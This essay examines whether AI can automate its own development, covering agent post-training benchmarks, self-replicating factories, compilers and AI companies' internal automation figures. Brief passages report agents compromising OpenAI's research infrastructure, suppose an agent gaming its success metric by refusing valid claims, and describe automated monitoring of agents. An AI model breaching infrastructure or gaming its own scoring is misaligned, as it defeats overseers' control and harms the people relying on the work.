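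The raw model scored 15.9 on the visible tests and 9.2 on the hidden ones. The agents' model scored 67.3 and 48.2, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Alibaba's own updated version, scored 66.5 and 47.9. The differences between the agents' model and Alibaba's are not statistically significant, but the team of agents matched Alibaba's release on average, and the hidden tests show that it did not do so by tuning the model to particular questions.

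The agents' version was better than the other model at household tasks and somewhat better at code, but clearly worse at logic and mathematics. Without the household tasks, it was about four points behind on both sets in the main measurement during the campaign. Alibaba's versions that reason at length before answering also did better than the agents' version, with the best scoring 80.5 and 63.0.

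The agents mostly combined methods that people had already invented. They trained the model on public examples of worked reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. They averaged the parameters of one another's models and finally trained on the shortest correct answers that the combined model produced.

The agents did contribute some ideas of their own. One agent noticed that its model repeated itself endlessly when it always chose the most likely next word, as most of the tests required. Reinforcement learning had not fixed this because the model practised on answers generated with some randomness, which rarely loop. The agent therefore had the model produce a quarter of its practice answers without randomness. With that change and a rebuilt set of problems, the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. Other agents then copied the idea.

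The agents' judgement about data was less impressive. All four built on the same public data set within the first hour and tested few alternatives. They caught examples that were too long or badly formatted, but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. The data set came from a stronger AI, so the agents benefited from a teacher model even though they could not consult one. Testing few alternatives and rarely checking answers would be much more damaging for a job without a good public data set.

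The campaign cost about $11,800. Chip time made up $10,800 of that, so cheaper agents would hardly have reduced the bill, though choosing better experiments might have. The agents were working only 9% of the time and mostly waited for training jobs and evaluations to finish. Returns diminished sharply, with the score reaching about 50 after $1,100 and about 60 after $2,400, while the last six points cost around $8,000.

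Zhou and colleagues set the goal and the scoring, supplied working starter code, removed test questions from the public data, and built the system that ran the jobs. In earlier versions, they also required a form for each training plan and approval for each experiment, but they found that this held stronger agents back. Yu and colleagues, however, found that fixed procedures helped GPT-5.4. The two experiments differ too much to settle the question, but better agents may need less advice on how to work. In both experiments, people set the goal and the scoring.

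Agents can also improve larger models. Du and colleagues started from a raw model with 35 billion parameters and beat the maker's version by 41.2% to 37.4% on one coding test and narrowly on another. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) sets a similar exercise with a 30-billion-parameter model that also handles images, sound and video, and gives agents eight GPUs for 24 hours.

Even so, this is only part of an AI company's work. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model that Zhou and colleagues used, Anthropic judges the model "far from substituting for" the company's own research scientists and engineers.

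### Tests of other building work

The tasks in MLE-bench are closer to building ordinary narrow AI. They are 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictor from supplied data. An agent might have to classify images or forecast a quantity from a table. Rank and colleagues cite a system that reached medal level in up to 47% of the contests, a 2025 figure that newer agents may well have passed. The organisers of each contest had already found a worthwhile question, gathered the data and decided how to score entries, which is much of what an insurer would pay a consultant to do.

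Other researchers automate the design of agents. An agent's performance can depend as much on the software that gives it tools and tracks its work as on its language model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% on the original PostTrainBench in OpenAI's own software but 7.7% in an open-source alternative. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that design agents. In ADAS, one agent programs others and searches for designs that work well. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code and evaluates the new versions. Such systems could improve a builder of narrow AI without training a new model, if they can reliably test which version is better.

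*Trains but Doesn't Learn* (Ding and Zhan, 2026) tests whether agents can deliver a working model to a customer. The customer supplies data and a goal, and the agent has to return a trained, evaluated and deployed model within a budget, with a person approving the work at a set point. A separate program scores each of the test's ten stages using the platform's own records rather than the agent's account of its work. Ding and Zhan ran four agents on models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and gave human engineers the same test for comparison.

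The paper's title refers to a failure in which the error on the training examples falls and no warning appears, yet the finished model is no better than the one the agent started with. This can happen when the model learns the wording of its examples without getting better at the task. An agent that checks only whether its training program ran would confidently deliver the failed model, so it has to compare the new model with the old one on cases that weren't in the training data.

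### Which build steps the tests cover

| Test | What people supply | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Early automated machine learning | Task, score, data, range of designs | Searches for a design and settings |
| MLE-bench | Task, score, data | Builds and trains a predictor |
| PostTrainBench | Task, score, raw model | Finds data, trains, checks results |
| Athanor | Task, score, raw model, starter code, screened data | Selects data, trains, chooses experiments |
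| Ding and Zhan | Goal, data, budget, approval | Trains, evaluates, deploys |

Agents clearly do a wider range of work now than in 2017. They handle much of the middle of the process, from finding public data to training a model and repairing it when something breaks. In nearly every test, though, someone else chooses the task and defines success. No test in the table covers maintenance over months or years.

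Researchers begin with jobs where somebody has already settled what a good answer is, because they need a known score to compare agents. To test whether an agent can choose a task well, they might have to run it in an insurance company for a year and see whether it saved money. To test maintenance, they would have to keep the system running while cars, repair methods and customers changed.

An agent could certainly propose a task and a scoring rule. For example, it could read an insurer's records, notice that adjusters spend most of their time on windscreen claims, and suggest a program for those. But its own score would be a poor way to judge that suggestion. If it measured success by how fast claims closed, it could build a program that closed them faster by refusing valid ones, and the program would pass every test the agent ran.

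## The industrial record of machines that make machines

Some industries have long used their own products to make more of them. Machine shops cut parts for new lathes on old ones, robots help assemble robots, and programmers use compilers to build compilers. The histories of these industries cover years of customers, breakdowns and changing needs, which controlled tests of AI leave out. They can show where one of these production loops slowed down and what people were still doing at that point, but not how a loop would behave with a machine that nobody had yet built. Many of the recent accounts also come from companies describing their own factories.

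### Machine tools

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a drill, cuts metal to a precise shape. The classic history of the American industry is Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963). At the start of that period, textile mills and gun makers mostly built their own machinery. Specialist firms gradually took over the work and sold machinery to many industries. Rosenberg argued that they could do this because making guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars required the same few operations, such as turning, drilling, milling and grinding. A firm that solved a problem for one customer could therefore sell the solution to others.

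Gun makers needed twist drills, and workers were filing the spiral grooves by hand. In 1862, the Rhode Island firm Brown & Sharpe introduced the universal milling machine, which could cut the grooves. Machine shops then found that it could also cut gears and many other parts, including parts for machine tools.

Machinists still set up and ran the machines, and people designed each new model. American factory workers in the 19th century were roughly twice as productive as English ones, and economists generally attribute much of the difference to special-purpose machine tools and the standardised parts they made possible. The effect on machine tool prices is harder to establish. McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, warns of "a data problem of formidable proportions" for the late 19th century.

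By the 1970s, one computer could run a group of machine tools. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a system at the manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand with six tools that could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor ran each shift, while the same output by manual methods would have taken about 30 machines and 30 operators. Despite this saving in labour, only about ten similar systems were running in the United States, Japan, Germany and the Soviet Union in 1975.

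### Robots that assemble robots

Freitas and Zachary expected robots to set off a stronger feedback loop. If robots made robots, they would get cheaper, more factories would buy them, and the extra automation would lower the price again. Between 1973 and 1976, Japan's industry ministry had already sponsored a study of a factory where ten people would do the work of about 750. Its goals included "self-reproduction".

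In September 1980, the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant in which robots would make other robots almost without human help. It planned to produce $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in the first year with 100 staff, and $300 million a year after five years with 200. Annual output per person would have more than doubled to $1.5 million, and the plant would have needed less than a tenth of an ordinary factory's workforce.

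Automation at FANUC then spread one process at a time. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) reported that a new factory was using many robots to assemble motors. In 2000, FANUC opened a plant where robots cut, bend, weld and paint the metal cabinets for robot controllers. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* calls this cabinet production the company's first attempt at full automation, although it began twenty years after the announcement of a nearly unmanned robot factory.

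FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes a mixture of automated and human work. Robots make the servo amplifiers, which power the motors, doing every step from mounting the circuit boards to testing. Machining can run unattended through nights and weekends, and finished robots move to their test area and are tested automatically. People still work beside robots to assemble heavy parts and machine-tool spindles. The account gives no staff numbers, so it doesn't show whether FANUC ever reached its 1980 target.

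The Swiss company ABB opened a $150 million robot factory in Shanghai in December 2022. ABB called it fully automated, and Xinhua's *ABB's largest robotics factory starts operation in Shanghai* (2022) said that there "robots make robots." *ABB opens robotics mega factory in Shanghai* (Wessling, 2022) lists driving screws, assembling parts and handling materials among the robots' tasks. The site also has an 8,000-square-metre research centre, about an eighth of its total area, so "fully automated" evidently refers to production, not design.

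The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number of robots in factories worldwide at 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. The federation expects annual installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. This is healthy growth for an industry, but much slower than the self-reinforcing growth Freitas and Zachary had in mind.

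### Humanoid robots that help build humanoids

The newest claims come from makers of humanoid robots. The Chinese company UBTECH started production at a plant in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives the plant's planned capacity as more than 10,000 robots a year. At one robot every ten minutes, making 10,000 would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly 210 eight-hour shifts.

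UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, so the new plant could make them at more than five times the rate the company was selling them. UBTECH's humanoids work alongside human staff in the plant, unstacking goods, stacking them on pallets, loading them and carrying them around. This work is useful, but it is a small part of making a robot.

UBTECH also reported sales of 16,123 humanoids of all sizes in those six months, which is hard to reconcile with counts from the research firm Counterpoint. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including about 16,000 in the third quarter. That leaves about 22,000 for the first half. Counterpoint attributes 43% of those to another company, AGIBOT, so about 12,500 remain for all other companies, fewer than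 UBTECH alone reported. UBTECH's total probably includes small models that Counterpoint leaves out.

Few of these robots seem to be building other robots. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in Counterpoint's third-quarter count. Reuters's *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) reports from a training centre in Liuzhou, where people in headsets guide humanoids through sorting crates and packing noodles to produce training data. A novice trainer might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer might need 50. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race*, concludes that makers have shown they can build humanoids at scale, and now have to show that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify building so many.

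### Closure and the last few per cent

People can say "robots make robots" whether the robots do almost all of the work or almost none of it. Engineers at a 1980 NASA summer study gave an extreme example, in which a robot inserts the one missing fuse into an otherwise complete copy of itself. The robot has, in a sense, reproduced itself, but whoever supplied the rest of the copy did nearly all the work.

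A study in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982) proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. It would mine lunar soil, make its own parts and produce another 100 tons of factory each year. The engineers measured self-sufficiency by closure, the share of a production loop's inputs that the loop makes for itself. For full closure, the factory would have to handle all the materials, generate all the energy and control every process itself.

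Designing such a factory is awkward because adding a machine to make one missing part can create a need for other parts. If the factory can't make ball bearings, it needs a bearing machine, which has parts of its own that something else must make. The list of parts ends only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind of part. This resembles the earlier condition that tools must improve faster than tasks get harder.

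Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90% to 96% closure was attainable for particular products. The remaining "vitamin parts", such as microchips and precision instruments, would come from Earth. The NASA team calculated that a factory could get more than 90% of its materials by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of output. Getting all of them would take 45 kilograms of soil for a factory designed around 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one that used the 84 elements in the team's model of American industry.

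Even a small outside share can stop exponential growth. Suppose each factory builds one copy of itself a year, and rockets can bring 20 tons of parts a year from Earth. If a 100-ton factory needs 5% of its mass from Earth, each copy uses 5 tons, so at most four new factories can appear each year. At 1%, the limit is 20 a year. In general,

new factory mass per year ≤ outside supply per year / outside share.

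| Factories after | No outside parts | 1% from outside | 5% from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 years | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 years | 1,024 | 132 | 36 |
| 20 years | 1,048,576 | 332 | 76 |

All three paths are identical for the first three years. After that, a 1% outside share allows five times as many new factories a year as a 5% share, but growth still becomes linear. The number of factories can keep doubling only if the outside supply also doubles or the outside share keeps shrinking.

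Some engineers would accept partial closure at first. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose landing as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People would operate it remotely, and the equipment would gradually make more of its own parts until it needed nothing from Earth. The plan still relies on reaching full closure, which the NASA team found to be the expensive part.

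Industry on Earth as a whole already has closure, since its machines can make every kind of machine it contains. But people mine, design, repair and manage at nearly every stage. Their work is an input from outside the loop of machines, like the bearings from Earth, and full automation would have to replace it.

### Compilers and automatic differentiation

Software loops come closer to closure because copying a program takes almost no material. In *Technological change in ICT*, Bresnahan (2019) applies Rosenberg's ideas to computing and points out that the main customer in some computing markets is also a technologist. People who write compilers, for example, use compilers all day, so they quickly notice when one is bad.

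A team under John Backus spent years writing IBM's Fortran compiler, which was released in 1957. It let a scientist write a short formula where a programmer had needed many machine instructions. In 1962, researchers at MIT wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp, so it could translate its own code. Employment in programming still rose enormously, because cheaper programming and cheaper computers made far more programs worth writing.

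The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use it to compile itself. They build the new version with an old compiler, then use the new version to compile its own code. This may produce a faster program, because the new version translates better. To test for errors, they compile the code again with the resulting program and check that the output is identical to it. The loop runs entirely by machine, but it gains nothing after the first round because further improvement requires somebody to change the code.

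Automatic differentiation similarly took over the work of calculating how each parameter of a neural network affects its error. For a model that multiplies an input *x* by a parameter *w* to predict *y*, the squared error and its rate of change are

*E* = (*wx* − *y*)², d*E*/d*w* = 2*x*(*wx* − *y*).

One such formula is easy, but a large network chains together thousands of operations. The software records each operation, then works backwards from the error, multiplying the rates of change. This gives the effect of every parameter on the error at once, and usually takes a few times as much computing as the prediction itself.

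Theano, Drexler's example in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, automated this work. The example is good, but Theano may deserve less credit for starting the deep learning boom. Alex Krizhevsky wrote by hand much of the code for AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won many researchers over to deep learning in 2012, including the code for these rates of change. Automatic differentiation probably mattered more afterwards, when researchers wanted to try thousands of unusual designs. They still had to think of the designs, and the number of people doing so grew.

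### Chip-design software

Chips run the software that engineers use to design the next chips. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and engineers drew its layout by hand. The largest AI processors now have more than 100 billion, too many to draw by hand. Simulators such as SPICE, which the University of California, Berkeley, released in 1973, let engineers test a circuit before making it. From the late 1980s, commercial programs could turn a written description of what a circuit should do into a network of basic components. Other programs place the components, connect them and check the result.

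Chip design tools made each transistor far cheaper to design, but companies used the savings to attempt much more complicated chips. Designing a leading processor now costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes a large team. Engineers still decide what the chip is for and how its main parts fit together. They also spend much of their time looking for mistakes, because correcting one after manufacture is slow and very expensive.

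AI has begun to take over some design choices too. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system that learned to arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, and Google used it for the processors it trains AI on. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, later found that older methods often did as well or better. Google's researchers objected that the group had skipped the system's preliminary training and given it too little computing power. Either way, the system automated one stage of a long process, and a factory still needs months to make the chip after the layout is finished.

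### Office software robots that find more work

An office software robot is a program that clicks, types and copies information between applications, as a clerk would. By 2015, the British mobile operator O2 had more than 160 of them handling 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, according to a case study by the management researchers Mary Lacity, Leslie Willcocks and Andrew Craig. They put the three-year return on investment at more than 650%.

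Companies also sell software for the first of the build steps, looking for more tasks that these robots could automate. Process mining software reads the time-stamped records in a company's systems and reconstructs the path of each order or claim. Other software records what workers do on their screens. Both kinds then count how often each sequence occurs and how long it takes. At an insurer, the counts might show that adjusters copy a policy number from an email into the claims system 3,000 times a week.

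That is an improvement on asking managers which tasks seem repetitive. But the software can detect only work that leaves a record, and it can't determine why an adjuster stopped to phone a garage. It also tends to find the most common tasks first, so each later candidate is repeated less often. By the earlier break-even formula, the savings therefore shrink unless the cost of building each automation also falls.

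Building and maintaining the robots proved harder. A robot that relies on fixed screen positions can stop working when a supplier moves a button. In a Deloitte survey from the late 2010s, only 3% of organisations had reached 50 or more robots. Vendors have since added language models that draft automations from written descriptions and cope better with screen changes, so that figure is a poor guide to what companies could do now.

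### Why the loops did not run away

In several of these industries, makers could produce more than customers wanted. When FANUC built its 750,000th robot, it was making about 8,000 a month and could make 11,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750000th robot*. Installations of industrial robots in Japan, where FANUC makes its robots, fell by 19% in 2025. Even if robots become cheaper, a buyer still needs a suitable job for one, factory space, and someone to install it.

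Lower prices should bring in more buyers, as Freitas and Zachary expected, but the loop lowers prices less than one might think. In an invented example, a robot costs $50,000 to make, including $10,000 for assembly labour. Robots take over the assembly, and their wear and tear costs $1,500 for each robot they make, so the cost falls to $41,500. The assembling robots are then cheaper to replace, so the $1,500 falls in proportion to about $1,250, and a new robot costs about $41,250. After that the cost barely changes. In general, the first round brings nearly all the savings, because robots' own work is only a small part of what goes into a robot, and the motors, chips, steel and engineering come from elsewhere.

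For the savings to keep compounding, machines would also have to make most of those inputs, and make them more cheaply each time. *Are self replicating machines feasible* argues that a self-replicating factory needs nearly 100% closure, which includes making the tools that make its parts. Companies have no commercial reason to aim for that. Buying microchips is much cheaper for FANUC than building a chip plant, so competition encourages companies to depend on outside suppliers.

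Maintenance also offsets part of each gain. FANUC is still renewing the building it opened in 2000 for automated cabinet production. According to FANUC, when it moved its machining into a single new factory in June 2024, it replaced old equipment and automated some of the machine setup, such as changing the jaws that hold metal in a lathe. Until then, people were still doing those small jobs, more than four decades after the company announced its nearly unmanned plant.

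These loops mostly did not cause mass unemployment in the trades that ran them. Rick Schneider, then president of FANUC America, argued in GE's *More robots more jobs* that American companies should buy robots to keep more of their workers. His company sold robots, so he had a commercial interest in the claim. A company that keeps its staff by automating may also take business from a rival that lays people off, and histories of individual firms can't separate these effects.

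### If machines did the designing

The most important objection to using this record as a forecast is that people always did most of the designing. Lathes cut the parts of better lathes only after someone had designed the better lathes. GCC stops improving after one round for the same reason. If AI could do the designing and coding, each round could start from a new design, and the improvement might continue.

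This objection is strong for software. A compiler needs almost nothing from outside except electricity, computers and ideas, so an AI that supplied good ideas would remove the main limit. Freitas and Zachary imagined something like this in 1981, when they predicted that a person would eventually state what a product should do and leave the remaining design details to a computer.

It is weaker for physical goods, though design work matters there too. An AI could design a simpler robot with fewer purchased parts, a cheaper way to make bearings, or a gripper that opens up a new market. Each would ease what first looks like a shortage of materials or customers. However, someone still has to build the new bearing plant and find out whether the bearings last. As in chip design, automating part of the design work also doesn't necessarily reduce the total effort, because engineers may use better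 tools to attempt harder products.

According to Rosenberg's history, machine-tool makers often improved their products because a customer brought them a new problem, such as the gun makers' need for drills. A machine that designs machines would also need some way to learn what is going wrong in other people's workshops. Programmers have an advantage because they can find many of the faults in their tools just by doing their own work.

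## AI companies that automate their own work

AI companies use their own products heavily, so their staff soon notice when a tool is bad, and they can fix it. Several now publish figures on how much of their research and engineering AI does. These figures cover parts of the work that controlled tests leave out, such as choosing what to build and keeping it running. But each company decides what to count and usually does the counting itself.

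### What the companies count

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counted the lines it could trace to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the tracing has gaps and some of the other lines came from older automatic tools, not from people. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Neither number measures who decided what the code should do.

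Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a broader measure. It is the source of the widely quoted figure that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, which is a share of the work, not of projects. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic arrived at the figure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks, drawn from staff records, workplace messages and other documents from July 2026, into a tree of 542 categories. Claude looked into how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's part in it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research organisation Epoch AI.

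An AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and a person only supervises. This is one level below full autonomy. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy by August, but more than 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. Part of the steep rise since then may come from the grading, because a task counts toward the total only when it moves from collaborating to leading, and many similar tasks could do so at about the same time. Claude also did the grading, which is a weakness of the measurement. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures.

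OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. Running time measures effort, so an agent that spends an afternoon on a hopeless idea adds as much to the total as one that spends it solving the problem. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts managers and people who run the computers as researchers.

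Google has been vaguer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as reporting that staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas. That description would cover a programmer who asks AI one question a day.

### AlphaEvolve and other efficiency gains

Google DeepMind has published more exact numbers for AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by trial and error. Language models generate changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. People supply the first program and the evaluator.

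In 2025, Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%. The kernel is a piece of low-level code that multiplies matrices, and speeding it up cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity on average. Google took these measurements itself, but they measure hardware time, which is much harder to misjudge than a programmer's productivity.

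Making the kernel 23% faster cut its running time by about 19%. That saved 1% of the total training time, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%. To make training much faster, an automated optimiser therefore has to speed up many such pieces of code, which either it or a person has to find.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model a small training program and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-times figure as a speed-up in real training, because the result depends on how much waste the starting program contained. Google's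 engineers had presumably removed most of the waste from Gemini's code before AlphaEvolve worked on it.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that kernels are unusually well suited to AI because a program can easily check the result. A program could also easily check the results in Anthropic's exercise. In both cases, the AI could test thousands of ideas without anyone having to confirm that they wanted a faster program.

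### Which build steps AI has taken over

AI companies have gone furthest in using AI to build AI. Chan and colleagues describe staff who delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some who delegate all their coding. In his survey of public evidence from May 2026, Clark concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. He is less sure about research, but he argues that the field rarely depends on a radical new idea. In his account, people mostly enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, and repair it, and AI is good at this. Clark has a stake in one of the companies, and Chan's co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, although many are academics who don't work for either company.

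People still often step in to help AI agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to study how agents did on its researchers' tasks. Among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 also failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

AI does more of the maintenance work than the controlled tests would suggest. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 repairs that together cut one class of errors by a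 factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years.

Anthropic picked these examples, and the time savings are guesses. OpenAI has more modest evidence that may be more informative. Its researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels where they used to ask colleagues for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. Those sessions weren't set up to measure AI, so nobody had a reason to make the numbers look good.

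People and AI share the work of getting data and testing. In mathematics and coding, reinforcement learning has reduced the need for examples written by people, but developers still need problems with answers that a program can check. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they go in. The company tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Expert engineers had missed those bugs, but the company would still have needed other ways to catch the rest.

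Anthropic has also largely automated the supervision of its agents. One system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further checks, and people read only the 50 or so with the highest priority. These monitors and reviewers are narrow automations made from a general model. They are among the clearest cases of an AI company automating a specific new job, although people decided the job needed doing.

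People still mostly choose the tasks and define success. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and agents designed their own experiments. The problem was an open one in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored solutions by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, but the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

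Anthropic has also tested models on smaller choices. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A Claude judge that knew how the session had ended compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. A model with that record would give a good second opinion to someone about to make a mistake, but only if those moments could be identified beforehand.

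People at OpenAI still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July 2026, they temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, and they paused one kind of training on their newest models for two weeks.

### Does more code mean faster progress?

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. More code is not necessarily better, and staff also use Claude for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building exploratory tools and doing overdue tidying. For similar reasons, a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had guessed that AI could write 90% of a company's code while making its engineers less than twice as productive.

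Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies. In his model, which METR (2026) published in July, researchers divide their time between coding and everything else, and they shift some of it when coding gets faster. Let *c* be the share of time that coding took before AI, *g* the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and σ the elasticity of substitution, here between code and other work. Then

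researcher's overall gain: *U* = [*c* × *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − *c*)]^(1/(σ−1))

increase in code: *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1).

When σ is 1, these reduce to *U* = *g*^*c* and *M* = *g*. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code then gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8 times. The gain hardly depends on σ, since it is about 2.7 when σ is 0.5 and 2.9 when σ is 2. It depends much more on *c*. If coding took 30% of their time instead, the gain at σ = 1 would be 1.9. The result also depends on new lines of code being as valuable as old ones, which Anthropic doubts. Kwa presents it as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

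Another method is to ask people how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat smaller. In a separate survey by METR (2026), respondents typically reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had also reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found it weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

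We have good reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Tools have improved a lot since then, and in February METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. But its new experiment couldn't reliably measure the change. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they may well have been the ones it helped most. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

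Even an accurate measure of researchers' productivity would not show how fast AI research is progressing, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress through faster staff would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough to double progress. The same evidence about staff could therefore mean that AI has barely changed the pace of progress or that it has nearly doubled it.

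### An outside estimate

METR staff then worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and saw internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure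 were 1.3 or 3 times.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that estimate is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. But progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers started to train models to reason at length. METR's comparison begins in March 2024, so that earlier change can't explain much of its result, but another new training method could.

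Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The scores of unreleased models also matter a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

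AI companies gain from looking advanced to investors and recruits, but they also have reasons to look safely short of a dangerous level of automation. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under double and an acknowledgment that the true figure might be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July.

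Company records are therefore good evidence of what work staff give to AI and how quickly that is changing. They are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without AI, because there is no identical company working without it to compare against.

### Review time and computing power

As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company describes this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *h* of the work keeps its old speed and the rest becomes *k* times as fast, the whole becomes

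1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

times as fast. Suppose reviewing code takes 20% of an engineer's time and everything else becomes eight times as fast. The engineer then gets through the work 3.3 times as fast, and 60% or more of the day goes to review. With infinitely fast coding, the limit is 5 times.

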